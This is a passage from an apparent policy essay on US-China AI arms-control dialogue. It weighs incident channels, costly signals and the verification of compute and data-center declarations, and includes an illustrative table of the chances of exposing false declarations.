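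The CSET paper doesn't dismiss the kind of channel Lonergan discusses. It says the United States benefited from the hotline to Moscow that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. But it warns that far more actors now send signals and that there are more opportunities to misread them, so it suggests that rivals use exercises and focused dialogues to work out in advance what each other's signals mean. The new AI dialogue would be an obvious place to do this.

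Lonergan's analysis suggests a reply to the demand for costly signals. The two governments are in a race that each badly wants to win, and they probably accepted the incident channel because it didn't slow either down. If negotiators had insisted on a costly commitment, there might be no channel. This is a good defense of the channel, but it doesn't make statements made through it more believable.

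### Looking for something to check

A third group of writers doubts that declarations can do enough, even when they are costly signals. They want agreements that each side can verify, though they disagree about how hard verification would be.

Daley considers what he calls a deliberately demanding case. The United States and China would each declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computing power, and would ban large runs that nobody had declared. The scheme would work roughly like this:

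1. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter.
2. A technical body run jointly by both countries would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence.
3. If something didn't match, the body could ask for limited access to the site.
4. The two governments would have settled beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

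The declarations would give each side warning of what the other was building, without limiting it. Daley thinks this would be a weaker bargain than a cap on AI capabilities, but easier to reach. The bargain requires both sides to expect that development will continue, that a small lead won't turn into a lasting monopoly, and that the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. Bessent's description of an American lead as the best defense suggests that the second condition may be hard to meet.

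Daley also doubts that better technology would settle the matter. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so either number would have left some doubt. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

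He expects the same difficulty with AI, and expects it to reinforce itself. As Coe and Vaynman found for weapons, access that provides assurance can also expose secrets. If negotiators narrow the access to protect secrets, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents can use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI tools for analyzing the records would catch more violations but also extract more secrets.

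In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that the main obstacle to verification is political. Nuclear verification has included both very intrusive inspections, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and remote monitoring, such as the network of stations that detects nuclear tests. Technology limited what inspectors could do, but domestic and international politics mattered more.

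Panda and McKeon also think people who write about AI often confuse two kinds of checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country isn't diverting material from its civilian nuclear program to weapons. Arms control verification lets the parties to an agreement judge whether each is keeping to its limits. An AI scheme modeled on the first would detect forbidden uses of computing power within a country. One modeled on the second would require the United States and China to first agree on limits, and they haven't agreed on any.

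Others focused more on what engineers could build. Mauricio Baker and co-authors concluded in 2025 that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. Some would use security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others would rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Because the methods overlap, a state that cheated would have to defeat several at once. But much of the technology still had to be built or tested against determined opponents.

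Relying on people fits the historical record better than relying on devices, since a defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. A secret AI project would probably also need many skilled workers, any of whom might talk.

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They propose turning broad goals for AI into concrete claims that can be checked, and discuss doing so through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They are cautious about how soon this could happen, because the mechanisms vary in maturity and finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research, more testing and the involvement of officials and companies.

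The official statements lack claims specific enough to check. An inspector could not test the statement "AI should remain under human control," but could, at least in principle, test the claim that no training run this year used more than a stated amount of computing power. A government that made the second claim without allowing any checks would still be making an unverified declaration, but a rival would know what evidence would disprove it.

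Advocates of verification have a strong argument against settling for an incident channel. Governments choose which incidents to report, and they are least likely to report those that would reveal a secret weapon. Panda and McKeon add that governments facing a dangerous technology find it hard to stop planning for the worst case, and uncertainty about a rival's capabilities makes such planning expensive. A promise to call after an accident does little to reduce that uncertainty.

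They also reply to CSET that a penalty for breaking a promise deters nobody unless someone can discover the breach. The disagreement is small, since CSET's own list of costly signals includes verification techniques.

This third group still has to work out what to do in the meantime. Trump opposes regulation that might slow innovation, neither government has publicly accepted checks on its AI systems, and Daley concedes that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." Lonergan's approach at least produces something the governments will sign now. Panda and McKeon suggest preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the late 1980s, when scientists from each country measured nuclear tests at the other's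 site.

### What a rival can see for itself

How much this matters depends heavily on what the declaration is about. Large data centers are buildings with cooling equipment and substantial power supplies, and satellites can find most of them. The chips inside are harder to count. The same chips can train a model or run one, for a bank or for an army, and satellite images look the same in each case. A finished model is a file that engineers can copy to another site. A government's intentions leave no physical trace until it acts on them.

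Suppose a state has ten very large data centers and declares only eight. If a rival has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, it has about a 74 percent chance of finding at least nine, which would prove the lie. The table compares this with invented chances of exposure for lies about other subjects. The last column applies the earlier honesty condition, assuming that the penalty is 4 and that exposure cancels the gain.

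| What the state declares | What a rival can see unaided | Chance of exposing a lie | Largest gain from lying that the penalty offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of very large data centers | Buildings, cooling and power lines | 74% | 11.2 |
| Number of AI chips in them | Power use and some trade records | 30% | 1.7 |
| What the chips are computing | Very little | 5% | 0.2 |
| How it will use future AI | Nothing | 0% | 0 |

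For the same penalty, the most valuable lie it deters about buildings is worth more than fifty times the most valuable lie it deters about what the chips are doing. Raising the penalty tenfold would help in the third row, but no penalty would be large enough in the last row.

A rival has the least need for declarations about things it can already see. An honest declaration that no Chinese data center was training a model for cyberattacks would be very valuable, but the United States would have no good way to distinguish it from a lie.

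Declarations may be most useful between these extremes, when a rival can see something but not interpret it. Suppose satellites find an enormous new building, and the Chinese government declares that it is a data center drawing 500 megawatts of power. American analysts can check that figure against the power lines. If it fits, they still won't know what model is inside, but they can rule out some of the larger projects they had feared, because the site's computing power limits how large a training run could be.

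This limit depends on how reliably computing power indicates capability. If engineers find a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, a declared total that once ruled out such a model no longer does. A government's old declaration could remain accurate while the danger from the same data center grew. A rival can assume that 300 missile launchers will be about as dangerous next year, but it would have to keep revising its estimate of what a declared amount of computing power could do, and it might not know about the latest training methods.

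Nearly everything the United States and China have declared about AI so far belongs in the last two rows of the table. Human control over nuclear weapons and human involvement in military operations are both matters of use. Visitors could watch two officers turn their keys in a launch control room, but they couldn't see how much the officers would trust a computer's warning of an attack.
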